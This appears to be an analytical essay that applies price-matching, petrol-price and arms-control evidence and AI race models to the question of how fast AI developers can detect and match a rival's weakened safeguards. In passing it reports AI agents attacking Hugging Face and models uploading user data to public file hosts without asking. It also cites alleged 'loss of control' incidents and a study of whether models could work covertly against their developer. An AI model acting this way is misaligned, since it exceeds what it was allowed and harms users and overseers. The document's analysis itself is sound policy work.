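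Price-matching guarantees also do less to keep prices high when customers must claim the lower price themselves. Hviid and Shaffer (1999) found in *Hassle Costs* that these guarantees can support monopoly prices only if firms match automatically. If customers must ask for a refund, any price increase is small, and in a market of similar firms prices don't rise, even if asking takes little effort.

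Even a small hassle in claiming a refund can undermine a price-matching guarantee. Suppose two similar shops charge $100 and claiming a refund takes $2 worth of a customer's time. If one shop cuts its price to $99, nobody will ask the other for a dollar back, and customers with no strong preference will buy from the cheaper shop. The guarantee therefore doesn't deter small cuts, so each shop has the usual reason to undercut the other and prices drift down in small steps.

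OpenAI's equivalent is the set of conditions in section 4.3 of its framework, which it is unlikely to work through if a rival makes only a minor cut to its safeguards. The rival could therefore weaken them gradually and meet no response for quite a while.

Hviid and Shaffer's result depends on firms setting prices simultaneously. *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders* (Trost, 2016) showed that when one firm sets its price before the other, guarantees can keep prices above the competitive level as long as hassle costs are below a certain threshold. AI developers often see a rival's release before making their own, so small frictions might not prevent matching, though large ones probably would.

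### Petrol prices after stations could see each other

Chile provides a test outside the laboratory. In February 2012 the government ordered petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The website covered the Santiago region from March and the rest of the country in stages by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used data on six cities from 2010 to 2013 to compare stations already on the website with stations not yet on it.

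Disclosing petrol prices on a website raised stations' margins by about 6.5 to 6.8 pesos a litre, or 9% to 10%. The website was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also let stations monitor each other's prices. Luco explains the increase with a model much like the critical-lag calculation. A station compares the profit from keeping a coordinated high price with the profit from undercutting its rival until the rival notices, followed by ordinary competition. If the rival notices sooner, the stations can sustain a higher price.

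The website also informed drivers, which pushed margins down while its effect on stations pushed them up. Luco measured how often people near each station searched for prices on a smartphone app. Margins rose least where people searched most, and in some of those areas they fell. This pattern supports his explanation, although he inferred the faster detection from prices and did not observe it directly. The country joined the website in five monthly stages, but his six cities cover only four, which leaves few independent comparisons. He used statistical methods designed for that problem.

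Evidence from other markets is mixed. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways in which signs showing nearby stations' prices reduced margins by 20%, and another in which online disclosure eventually lowered supermarket prices in Israel. In Perth, Australia, stations had to report their next-day prices to the authorities, and they took twelve years to learn to coordinate through the system. So transparency can soften competition, but not reliably, and sometimes only after a long delay.

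In one case, less information for one firm led to higher prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied a petrol market in which an antitrust settlement cut off one retailer's access to frequent, detailed data on its rivals' prices, after which competition softened. Byrne and colleagues argue that the retailer's lack of data worked as a commitment to the price it had set.

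Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices aren't just down to the war*, describing what appears to be the same case, names the retailer as Coles. Its rivals knew it would not react immediately to their price cuts and had less incentive to start a price war, and the industry gained an estimated 33 million Australian dollars a year. This does not fit the simple formula, in which a slower response always makes undercutting more attractive. A developer that is slow to react might likewise reassure rivals whose main worry is getting drawn into a race, but only if it is also known for restraint.

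### Detection and breakout in arms control

The stakes in arms control are closer to those that worry AI developers. The American strategist Fred Iklé described the central problem in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Negotiators were then preoccupied with inspection, but Iklé argued that the risk of discovery would not be enough to deter a government from breaking an agreement. The government would also consider how the other side would respond, and whether that response would hurt it more than the violation helped. If it expected only protests, good inspection would not stop it.

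Germany's rearmament shows how large the gap between detection and response can be. In March 1935 Germany openly announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited, so other countries knew of the violation immediately. Britain, France and Italy protested, but Britain, like Salop's seller, chose to tolerate a violation it knew about. In June it signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a larger fleet than the treaty did.

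Nuclear negotiators later quantified the time available for a response as "breakout time", which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimate it from the state's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and its existing uranium stockpile. Building a usable weapon would take longer.

| Period | US estimate of Iran's breakout time |
|---|---|
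| Before the 2015 nuclear agreement | Two to three months |
| While Iran kept to the agreement's limits | At least a year |
| July 2024, six years after the United States withdrew | One or two weeks |

The last estimate came from US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, before Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

Breakout time is closer to the critical lag than to the response lag, because it measures how long other governments have before the violator secures its gain. Their response lag includes the time needed for inspectors to notice the violation, for governments to agree on a response, and for that response to take effect. Under the 2015 agreement, for example, United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint to the Security Council unless the Council voted otherwise. That was well within a breakout time of one year, but too slow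 once breakout time had fallen to two weeks, when only a military response would have been fast enough.

The nuclear agreement with Iran made deterrence more credible mainly by giving other countries more time to respond. Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and kept only a small stockpile of low-enriched uranium, so any attempt to produce enough uranium for a bomb would have taken longer. This approach may be useful where nobody can respond much faster.

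The Iranian case is weak evidence, though, that faster responses produce restraint. Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks for several years, and Iran is not known to have produced weapons-grade uranium for a bomb during that time. It may have feared a military attack, or it may have had other reasons not to proceed. Breakout estimates measure how much time other governments had to respond, so they cannot show how much that time influenced Iran's decision.

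### From prices to safeguards

The laboratory results are the strongest support for the formula, and they suggest treating the critical lag, L*, as an upper limit. Cooperation was common when responses took about 1% of a 60-second game. It failed when they took a quarter of the game, even though defecting at the start would not have been profitable against a partner who matched. An AI developer that expected to respond just within L* should therefore not count on deterring anyone. Salop's contracts and Hviid and Shaffer's hassle costs suggest that the response should also be close to automatic and apply to small violations as well as large ones, a requirement that neither AI clause meets.

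The comparison with prices is weaker after a move has been matched. When one petrol station matches another's price cut, the two are roughly back where they started. The station that cut first keeps the profit it made while it was cheaper, but it has no advantage in later sales, because the drivers who filled up there have little reason to return.

Matching a safeguard may not restore the earlier position in this way, because B keeps any better model it built before A responded. B is then more like a state that has already finished its bomb. Restoring sanctions would punish that state without removing the weapon.

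Matching a price cut also benefits the public, whereas matching a safeguard cut exposes the public to two careless developers instead of one. A petrol station can match a rival's price cut without worrying about harming its customers. A developer that believes its own warnings about AI would find it much harder to match a rival's safeguard cut, and the rival will know this when deciding whether to weaken its safeguards.

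## What delays a response among AI developers?

An AI developer's response lag, which the critical-lag formula represents as a single number, covers several stages. After developer B weakens a safeguard where nobody outside the company can see it, developer A has to notice a sign of the change, check whether B's safeguards are weaker, decide what to do, and carry out the decision, which may mean training, testing and releasing a new model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have used its matching clause, so no complete response is available to measure. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from related events, mostly accidents and cases in which developers tightened their safeguards.

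### Hidden internal use

The lag begins when B relaxes its safeguards, which can be well before B releases anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research in isolated environments, internal deployment (in which employees use the model for practical work), and external deployment. Rivals usually can't examine a model until external deployment. By then B's employees may have been using it for months to write code and run experiments, and B largely decides how long that period of internal use lasts.

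OpenAI's Astra was advanced enough to test at least 27 days before customers could use it. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that the model might have Critical cyber capability, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, two days before the release began. Rivals learned of the model's capability in August from OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI has kept GPT-6.1 Astra internal for longer. Press reports of 28 September said that OpenAI had shelved its planned release, and seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model it was holding back.

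Outside measurement adds to the delay. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. Rivals may have learned about the model sooner by other routes, but they could not have learned much about its safeguards that way.

A developer's safeguards are harder for rivals to see than its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and use of models with tools. A rival could not have known this before OpenAI published it on 18 August. OpenAI now aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, but its competitors receive no such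 alert.

Rivals may never detect a small relaxation of safeguards. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. If a company quietly dropped such a rule, it would gain two weeks on each such model, and its rivals would see only that its research was going well.

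Anthropic's reporting rules allow a rough estimate of how long a larger change could stay hidden even at a company that follows its own policy. Under version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months, and generally discloses noteworthy changes in safeguards in the next report. Version 3.4 allows a report to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard just after one report's cut-off date, the next report could come up to seven months later. Some events require an earlier update, including the public release of a significantly more capable model. Anthropic may also redact the public version of a report.

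### Detection

A rival may learn that a developer has relaxed a safeguard because the developer discloses it, an employee talks or something goes wrong. Developers do not publish the dates on which they deliberately weakened safeguards, so accidents have to serve as a proxy. The table shows how long outsiders waited in 2026 to learn of five safeguard failures.

| Developer | When it happened | When outsiders learned | Delay |
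|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, access in Australia | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Google | May 2026 | September 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI, file upload | January 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 8 months |
| OpenAI, file upload | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |

The last two cases come from *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Models had put data on public file-hosting services without asking the user. The median delay in the table is about four months.

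A deliberate relaxation of a safeguard would probably stay hidden longer than an accident. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked sufficient controls to catch these incidents, so part of the delay may have occurred because the company itself didn't know about them. A developer that weakens a safeguard on purpose knows from the start and has a commercial reason to keep quiet. But several employees would have to know about the decision, and one of them might object publicly.

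The table also leaves out anything that is not publicly known. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The count is an allegation, and the state may count incidents differently from OpenAI. But if it is even roughly right, the cases with known dates are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

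Detection is much faster when an outsider is harmed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Most relaxations of safeguards would have no victim to raise the alarm. If B halves its testing time and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside B has a reason to investigate.

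OpenAI has since promised quicker disclosure. Fried and Sabin report that it will disclose an incident within six business days if the case is ready, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer. These targets would shorten the delays in the table considerably, but an employee first has to notice the problem and flag it. The targets also concern misbehaviour by models, so a decision by management to accept weaker safeguards may not count.

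### Confirmation

If A suspects that B has relaxed a safeguard, how quickly A can confirm this depends on which safeguard it is. A can test the filters on a released model within days by asking it for dangerous help. For monitoring inside B's offices, the isolation of its training environments and the security of its model weights, A has to rely on whatever B publishes, because it cannot test these directly.

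Published figures may not settle the question even when a developer wants to be open. In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, to help create a common measure of AI progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures, because OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code. The strength of a company's safeguards should be harder to quantify than capability, which is what perplexity measures.

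Reviews by people with access give some idea of the time involved. Anthropic asks the external reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that its own model, Astra, was Critical to concluding that it was. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether its models could work covertly against the company and whether anyone would notice. A rival has no such access, so one to four months looks optimistic for anything that A cannot test from outside.

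OpenAI's clause makes this stage particularly demanding. A rival that weakens its safeguards before reaching the High threshold does not trigger the clause. Even above that threshold, OpenAI would struggle to "rigorously confirm" what was happening inside another company, so it would often have to wait for the rival's release.

OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, so it would also need to know roughly how strong the rival's remaining safeguards were. A leaked memo showing that the rival had cut back its monitoring might prove that it had relaxed its safeguards, but not show how far OpenAI could relax its own. Working that out could easily take longer than confirming that the rival had relaxed.

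### Decision

Confirmation is only one of OpenAI's four conditions. Staff could start on the risk judgement and the public announcement before confirmation, but OpenAI cannot set the new level of safeguards until it has confirmed what the rival has done. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, or asks for further evaluation first. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

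The required announcement may delay OpenAI's response more than anything else. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If OpenAI announced that it was lowering its safeguards because a competitor had done so, it would give the state evidence for that claim, so its lawyers would surely want time to consider the announcement first.

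Anthropic requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals before it is committed to delay, and acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack this evidence. Without it, Anthropic doesn't need to wait for proof before speeding up, so the requirement adds time mainly when developers try to return to restraint. The requirement also weakens deterrence, because if Anthropic never had strong evidence that B was careful, B's relaxation doesn't release Anthropic from a commitment to delay, and B has no new response to fear.

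Anthropic's internal procedure could slow it down more. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers already impose much of the risk, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much this comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if that argument plays a major role, but they can move fairly quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, at intervals of 27 to 43 days, and its rules require board approval for each change. The changes included a comprehensive rewrite and revised capability thresholds, but a decision to accept more risk of catastrophe from a particular model would presumably be more contentious.

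### Execution

Some responses take only days once A has decided. For example, engineers could switch off OpenAI's new monitoring and almost immediately put the computing power it used to other work.

Other safeguards are harder to undo because they are built into how the company organises its systems and teams. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited service fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work. On 18 August, about a month after it had identified its agents' role, a significant number were still paused. Loosening controls should take less checking than tightening them, but engineers would still have to rebuild connections they had removed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens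 of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and similar work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These staff would need time to pick up their old projects.

If A needs a better model to compete, execution takes months. OpenAI's framework implies that a "generational" advance, such as the one from its model o1 to o3, took about 20 weeks in 2024. The framework lists making such an advance in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 as one sign of Critical self-improvement, and gives four weeks as an example. AI assistance with research may have shortened development times since 2024.

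Testing and release add further delay, which a determined company can shorten. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In November 2026, OpenAI described the opposite trend. A model now needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and the company acknowledged that its requirements slow releases. A developer with long reviews can save more time by cutting them.

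Release dates can make execution look faster than it is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, 19 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. If a generation takes about 20 weeks, Anthropic must have begun work on Opus 5.5 long before Astra's release. The 19 days show how close the two companies already were, but are little evidence of how long Anthropic would have needed to respond to a surprise.

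A could respond quickly with a stronger model only if it had already finished one and was holding it back for safety reasons. It could then release the model within days or weeks of deciding to match. OpenAI might do this with GPT-6.1 Astra. Delaying release therefore leaves A able to respond quickly, while delaying training does not. But B may doubt that A would release a model it considers unsafe.

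### Matching a policy and regaining a position

A developer can promise to match a rival's policy within a day, but carrying out the promise can take much longer. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four evaluators on 16 November, 65 days later, and thezvi judged that their access still fell short of what Altman had pledged. OpenAI was matching a stronger safeguard, which a company has to build. Matching a weaker one would often be quicker, because the company only has to stop doing something.

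Weakening a safeguard to match B does not recover the time A has already lost. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

Suppose that three weeks into this delay, Anthropic learned that an equally advanced rival had dropped its own safeguards and started training in November. Anthropic could end the delay immediately. The two companies' policies would then match, but the rival would have a three-week head start and, if both trained at the same speed, would finish three weeks earlier. Anthropic would catch up only if it worked faster than the rival or the rival ran into trouble.

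Anthropic does not expect to make up all the time lost to its own planned delay. UA.News says the company's continued smaller-scale research will recover only part of it. The loss also grows with the length of the earlier stages. If Anthropic needed ten months to detect and confirm that the rival had relaxed its safeguards, it could still change its own policy in a day but would have ten months of the rival's work to catch up with.

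The response lag in the formula ends somewhere between these two events. B loses nothing from a new policy until A acts on it. B's payoff starts to fall when A's faster work begins to win back customers, investors or researchers, which can happen before A has fully caught up. Whether A ever catches up is a separate question about how long leads last.

### How long the whole response takes

Adding up the stages gives a rough range for the total delay. In the fast case, B openly releases a model with weak filters, A tests them, and A responds by loosening its own filters or releasing a model it already has. In the other two cases, B relaxes its safeguards in private and A has to produce a new model.

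| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden use and detection | None | 4 months | 11 months |
| Confirmation | 2 weeks | 2 months | 4 months |
| Decision | 1 week | 1 month | 2 months |
| Execution | 1 week | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 1 month | 10 months | 23 months |

The first row uses the disclosure delays of 2026, and the second uses the time people with inside access have needed. The decision row is mostly guesswork. The slow estimate for execution allows 20 weeks for a generation of models, plus some time for testing and release. The middle estimate assumes AI assistance has shortened the work.

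Even the slow total is just under the critical lag of 2.2 years in the original example, but that example used invented payoffs. If relaxing safeguards alone were worth 10 a year instead of 4, the critical lag would be six months, and the middle estimate of ten months would be too slow. A longer lag also means each developer must be more confident that the other will match. With the original payoffs, matching is the better choice if the probability that the other developer matches is at least 2% for a one-month lag, 26% for ten months and 80% for 23 months.

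The total ranges from one month to two years, and most of the uncertainty comes from the stages before A decides anything. A could shorten the total by starting to train a model while still checking its suspicions. The response could also take much longer than 23 months, because A may never find out about a relaxation that harms nobody outside B.

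## What if a rival can advance in secret before anyone can respond?

The critical-lag formula leaves out two possible consequences of hidden development. Developer B could keep the advantage it gained in secret, and if Developer A responded by racing too, the race might end in a disaster that ruined them both.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model a race between firms and find that a deadline for responding exists only when racing is moderately dangerous. If racing is fairly safe, no response is fast enough to deter it. If racing is very dangerous, the firms can hold back no matter how long they would take to discover a rival's advance.

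### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm controls. The level of safety knowledge is the safety threshold, and there is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below it. Above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate λ, and would end both firms' profits for good. If λ is 0.75, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 53%. The rate may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold.

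Each extra unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that logarithm by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. When the firms pace, both advance at speed g, exactly on the safety threshold, and run no risk.

Fudenberg and Koh then add secrecy. A new capability stays inside the firm for a fixed time L, during which the rival cannot see it. It brings in profit or creates risk only once the firm deploys it after that time. Assuming that risk starts at deployment understates the danger of internal models. OpenAI's pause of frontier models in its research clusters suggests that it considered them dangerous before any release.

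Suppose both firms are pacing and B secretly speeds up from g to 1. A finds out after a time L and starts racing too. By then B has gained L(1 − g) on A, and because neither firm can go faster than 1, A never closes the gap. A's faster work also takes another L to reach the market, so B's commercial advantage keeps growing until 2L after B sped up.

### When a deadline exists

Proposition 4 of the paper states the condition under which the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. The condition depends on the "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make a joint race from the safety threshold exactly as bad as it is under the actual, possibly rising, rate.

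If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium sustains joint pacing at any lag. When the firms race together instead of pacing together, they advance faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that gain in profit growth, both firms prefer the race, so the threat of one deters neither.

If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, joint pacing is an equilibrium at every lag. A firm gains more from racing alone than from racing alongside its rival because the rival's progress doesn't cut into its profit, which grows faster by (1 − g)α. When the hazard is at least that large, a firm doesn't benefit from racing alone even if the rival never finds out. The equilibrium therefore doesn't depend on deterrence, and the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's proof is to pace regardless of what the rival does.

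Between these two cutoffs, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than a finite critical lag, L*. The firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would gain by racing alone for long enough. Each firm therefore paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, then races forever. Matching makes a difference only in this range, which is (1 − g)β wide. If AI developers did little damage to each other's profits by advancing, β would be small, the range would be narrow, and a matching clause would make little difference.

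The result for the middle range also requires the disaster rate's ceiling, the highest value it can reach however far the leader gets above the threshold, to be below (1 − g)α. This ensures that A would want to carry out its threat. The condition adds nothing when the rate is constant, because the effective hazard then equals the ceiling. But with a rising rate, the effective hazard could be below (1 − g)α and the ceiling above it, and Proposition 4 doesn't cover that case.

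Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk. If B will race regardless, B's racing sets the level of danger, and A only loses profit by holding back. So even when the hazard is high enough to sustain pacing without any threat, two firms that each expect the other to race may both race, as in the stag hunt.

### A worked case

One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Replacing their rising disaster rate with a constant one gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The table compares the values of three courses of action per unit of the firm's initial profit. The critical lags are calculated from the paper's formula and are in model time, not years.

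| Disaster rate λ | Racing alone, never noticed | Pacing together | Racing together | Critical lag L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.526 | 0.400 | 0.417 | None; pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.476 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.333 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.313 | No limit |

To find L*, Fudenberg and Koh set the value of deviating equal to the value of pacing. The value of deviating, B(L), has two parts, the profit from racing while the rival still paces and the profit from racing after it has found out. With a constant disaster rate it simplifies to:

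B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

Here a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Racing alone forever is worth 1/a, racing together is worth 1/b, and pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.4. The critical lag L* has the same formula as before, with these three values replacing T, R and P in the order given in the table, and a replacing ρ. At λ = 0.75, L* = (1/2.25) ln[(0.444 − 0.364)/(0.444 − 0.400)], which is 0.27.

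The resemblance shows how shared risk affects the earlier argument. A higher disaster rate lowers the value of racing, whether alone or together, while the value of pacing stays at 0.4. The temptation shrinks faster than the punishment, so A has longer to respond, and at λ = 1 the temptation is gone.

At λ = 0.75 and the critical lag, B's lasting lead raises B's profits by 14% over those in a level race, for as long as the race continues. If A could instead draw level as soon as it found out about B's advance, the critical lag would be about 0.61, more than twice as long.

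The deadline for detecting a rival's secret advance also depends on the speed of safety research. At λ = 0.6 and g = 0.5, A must detect the advance within 0.09 units of time. If safety advanced at 0.7 instead, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.6 and there would be no deadline, because a pacing firm would already be moving at 70% of full speed and would gain less by racing.

The lags depend on how long a unit of time is, so they don't give a deadline for real developers. If a unit were a year, the three finite lags would be about one, three and seven months. The earlier middle estimate for hidden use, confirmation and decision totaled seven months, which would be just fast enough at λ = 0.9 and too slow at the lower rates. But the discount rate would then be 3 a year, meaning that firms valued a profit one year away at only 5% of its full amount. If a unit were ten years, the discount rate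 would be a more ordinary 0.3 a year and the lags would run from about ten months to six years, but profits would grow more slowly than seems right for AI. The pattern across disaster rates is therefore more informative than any single lag.

### Would A really race in reply?

A threatens to join a race that could destroy A itself, so B might reasonably doubt the threat. Proposition 4 is about Nash equilibrium, which can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore show separately that, in the middle range, racing is A's best choice once A discovers B's move, whatever else B may be hiding.

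In the worked case, A would lose more by slowing down than it could save. The leader in a race moves away from the safety threshold at a rate of 1 − g, which here is 0.5 per unit of time. Giving up one unit of capability could therefore delay each level of danger by at most two units of time. At λ = 0.75, that delay would improve A's chance of surviving to any given date by a factor of at most 4.5. But a unit of capability multiplies A's profit by 7.4, so A does better by racing. The result needs a ceiling on the disaster rate because the saving could exceed the loss if that rate could climb above 1.

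Once B is ahead, A can't reduce the risk by slowing down, because only the more capable firm's position affects it. A's threat to respond is credible in this model largely because B has already created the danger and A's response adds nothing to it.

Even a leader may prefer to keep racing. One example uses the same α, β, r and g, with a rising disaster rate and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of its rival can either keep racing or slow to the safe speed until the rival catches up and then race. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing straight away and 0.3396 by slowing first. The difference is only about 1.5%, so a small change in the assumptions could reverse the result.

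The assumption that A's reply adds no risk is hard to accept for AI, because a second developer with weak safeguards has its own models that thieves can steal and criminals can misuse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) mentions the possibility that a second firm near the frontier matters almost as much as the leader, but doesn't solve that case.

Suppose, as a simple extension of the worked case, that A's racing adds its own disaster rate to B's. Racing still makes A's profit grow faster than pacing does, by (1 − g)α = 1, so A should race as long as the added rate is below 1. At λ = 0.75, A would race in reply even if this doubled the total disaster rate to 1.5. The critical lag would then rise from 0.27 to 0.57, because B would have more to fear from A's reply. A more dangerous reply can therefore strengthen deterrence, provided A is still willing to make it.

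A's willingness to race in reply depends on how bad it considers a disaster. In both papers, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. If A considered a disaster five times as bad as losing those profits, it would race in reply only if doing so added less than 0.2 to the disaster rate. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about the harm to society, which is true when both firms care. A developer that weighed disasters so heavily would not need deterring. The difficult case is a careful A facing a careless B. A matching clause would be most useful there, but B would also have the most reason to doubt that A would follow through.

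A could also choose a milder reply than racing forever. In the version of the model without secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which a firm that falls behind races only until it has caught up. The leader eventually pauses to let the other firm catch up, because it would rather avoid a disaster, and then both pace. This milder threat can sustain pacing whenever the harsher one can. It would suit a company that wanted to return to restraint, but it depends on the leader pausing, and the leader keeps racing if safety research is too far behind.

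People seem inclined to race in response to a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

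Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, and the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly. Players responded more to the opponent's last move. In the fullest statistical models (2,888 choices by 338 people), the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher after the opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, and a developer that has just discovered a rival's secret lead is in that position.

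This evidence is limited because the analysis of opponents' moves was exploratory, done after Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their two preregistered hypotheses. More importantly, Unsafe players endangered only themselves. The experiment shows that people will take a large personal risk to keep up, which makes a threat to race more believable, but it doesn't show that they would take that risk if everyone shared it.

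There is also a theoretical reason to think companies might race despite the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

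### When the secret is that a rival has stopped

So far B has been hiding that it is going faster. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider the opposite problem, in which both firms are already racing and neither can tell straight away that the other has stopped. Two AI developers would be in this position if deterrence had failed and they wanted to restore their safeguards.

In this model, each firm decides only when to stop, and stopping is permanent. The risk comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, though they keep earning profits from what they have built. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay that averages 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing therefore cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

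If each firm instantly sees what the other does, the race has a limit. At some point the technology becomes so dangerous that a firm would rather stop than extend its lead over a rival that has already stopped. When one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too, so neither goes beyond that point in any equilibrium.

When detection is slow, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the disaster that its rival may cause. If the average delay in detection is too long, each firm prefers to continue for as long as the other does, so there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Other equilibria in which both stop still exist, so slow detection does not make endless racing inevitable.

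Firms may be able to tolerate surprisingly long delays. In one example, with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, racing forever is worth 1.18 per unit of current profit and a joint stop is worth 10. Endless racing remains an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, even though a continuing race would bring disaster after one unit on average. A firm that stops first and is never noticed gets 0.74. Because a joint stop is worth so much more, stopping first is worthwhile if there is about a 5% chance, after discounting, that the rival notices in time.

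When detection is faster than this, each firm would still like the other to stop first, since the one that stops second gains a small lead. Fudenberg and Koh put an upper bound on how far this contest carries the technology past the point where the firms would have stopped with instant news. If ω is larger than a cutoff ω_c, the expected overshoot in any equilibrium is at most:

1/ω + eΛ/(κ(ω − ω_c)), where ω_c = eΛ(r + Λ)/κ

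In this formula, e is 2.718, κ is the lowest rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit while the two are level, and Λ is an upper limit on the sum of the disaster rate and that rate of loss. In the example, κ is 0.25 and Λ is 1.25, so the bound applies once the average delay is below about 0.054. The bound is 0.18 for a delay of 0.01 and 0.08 for a delay of 0.005. It shrinks as the delay gets shorter because a firm cannot gain much by holding out if its rival's stop will soon become known, while both firms lose steadily as the race goes on.

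### Why faster detection can first make things worse

These results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm may be facing a rival that will never stop. They call the probability that the rival is rational "trust", and find three zones.

When trust is low, no firm stops in any equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, rational firms may all stop at an agreed time, but they may also race forever. When trust is high, a firm may be willing to stop first without knowing what its rival will do. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this is at most the square of the high-trust threshold divided by the actual level of trust.

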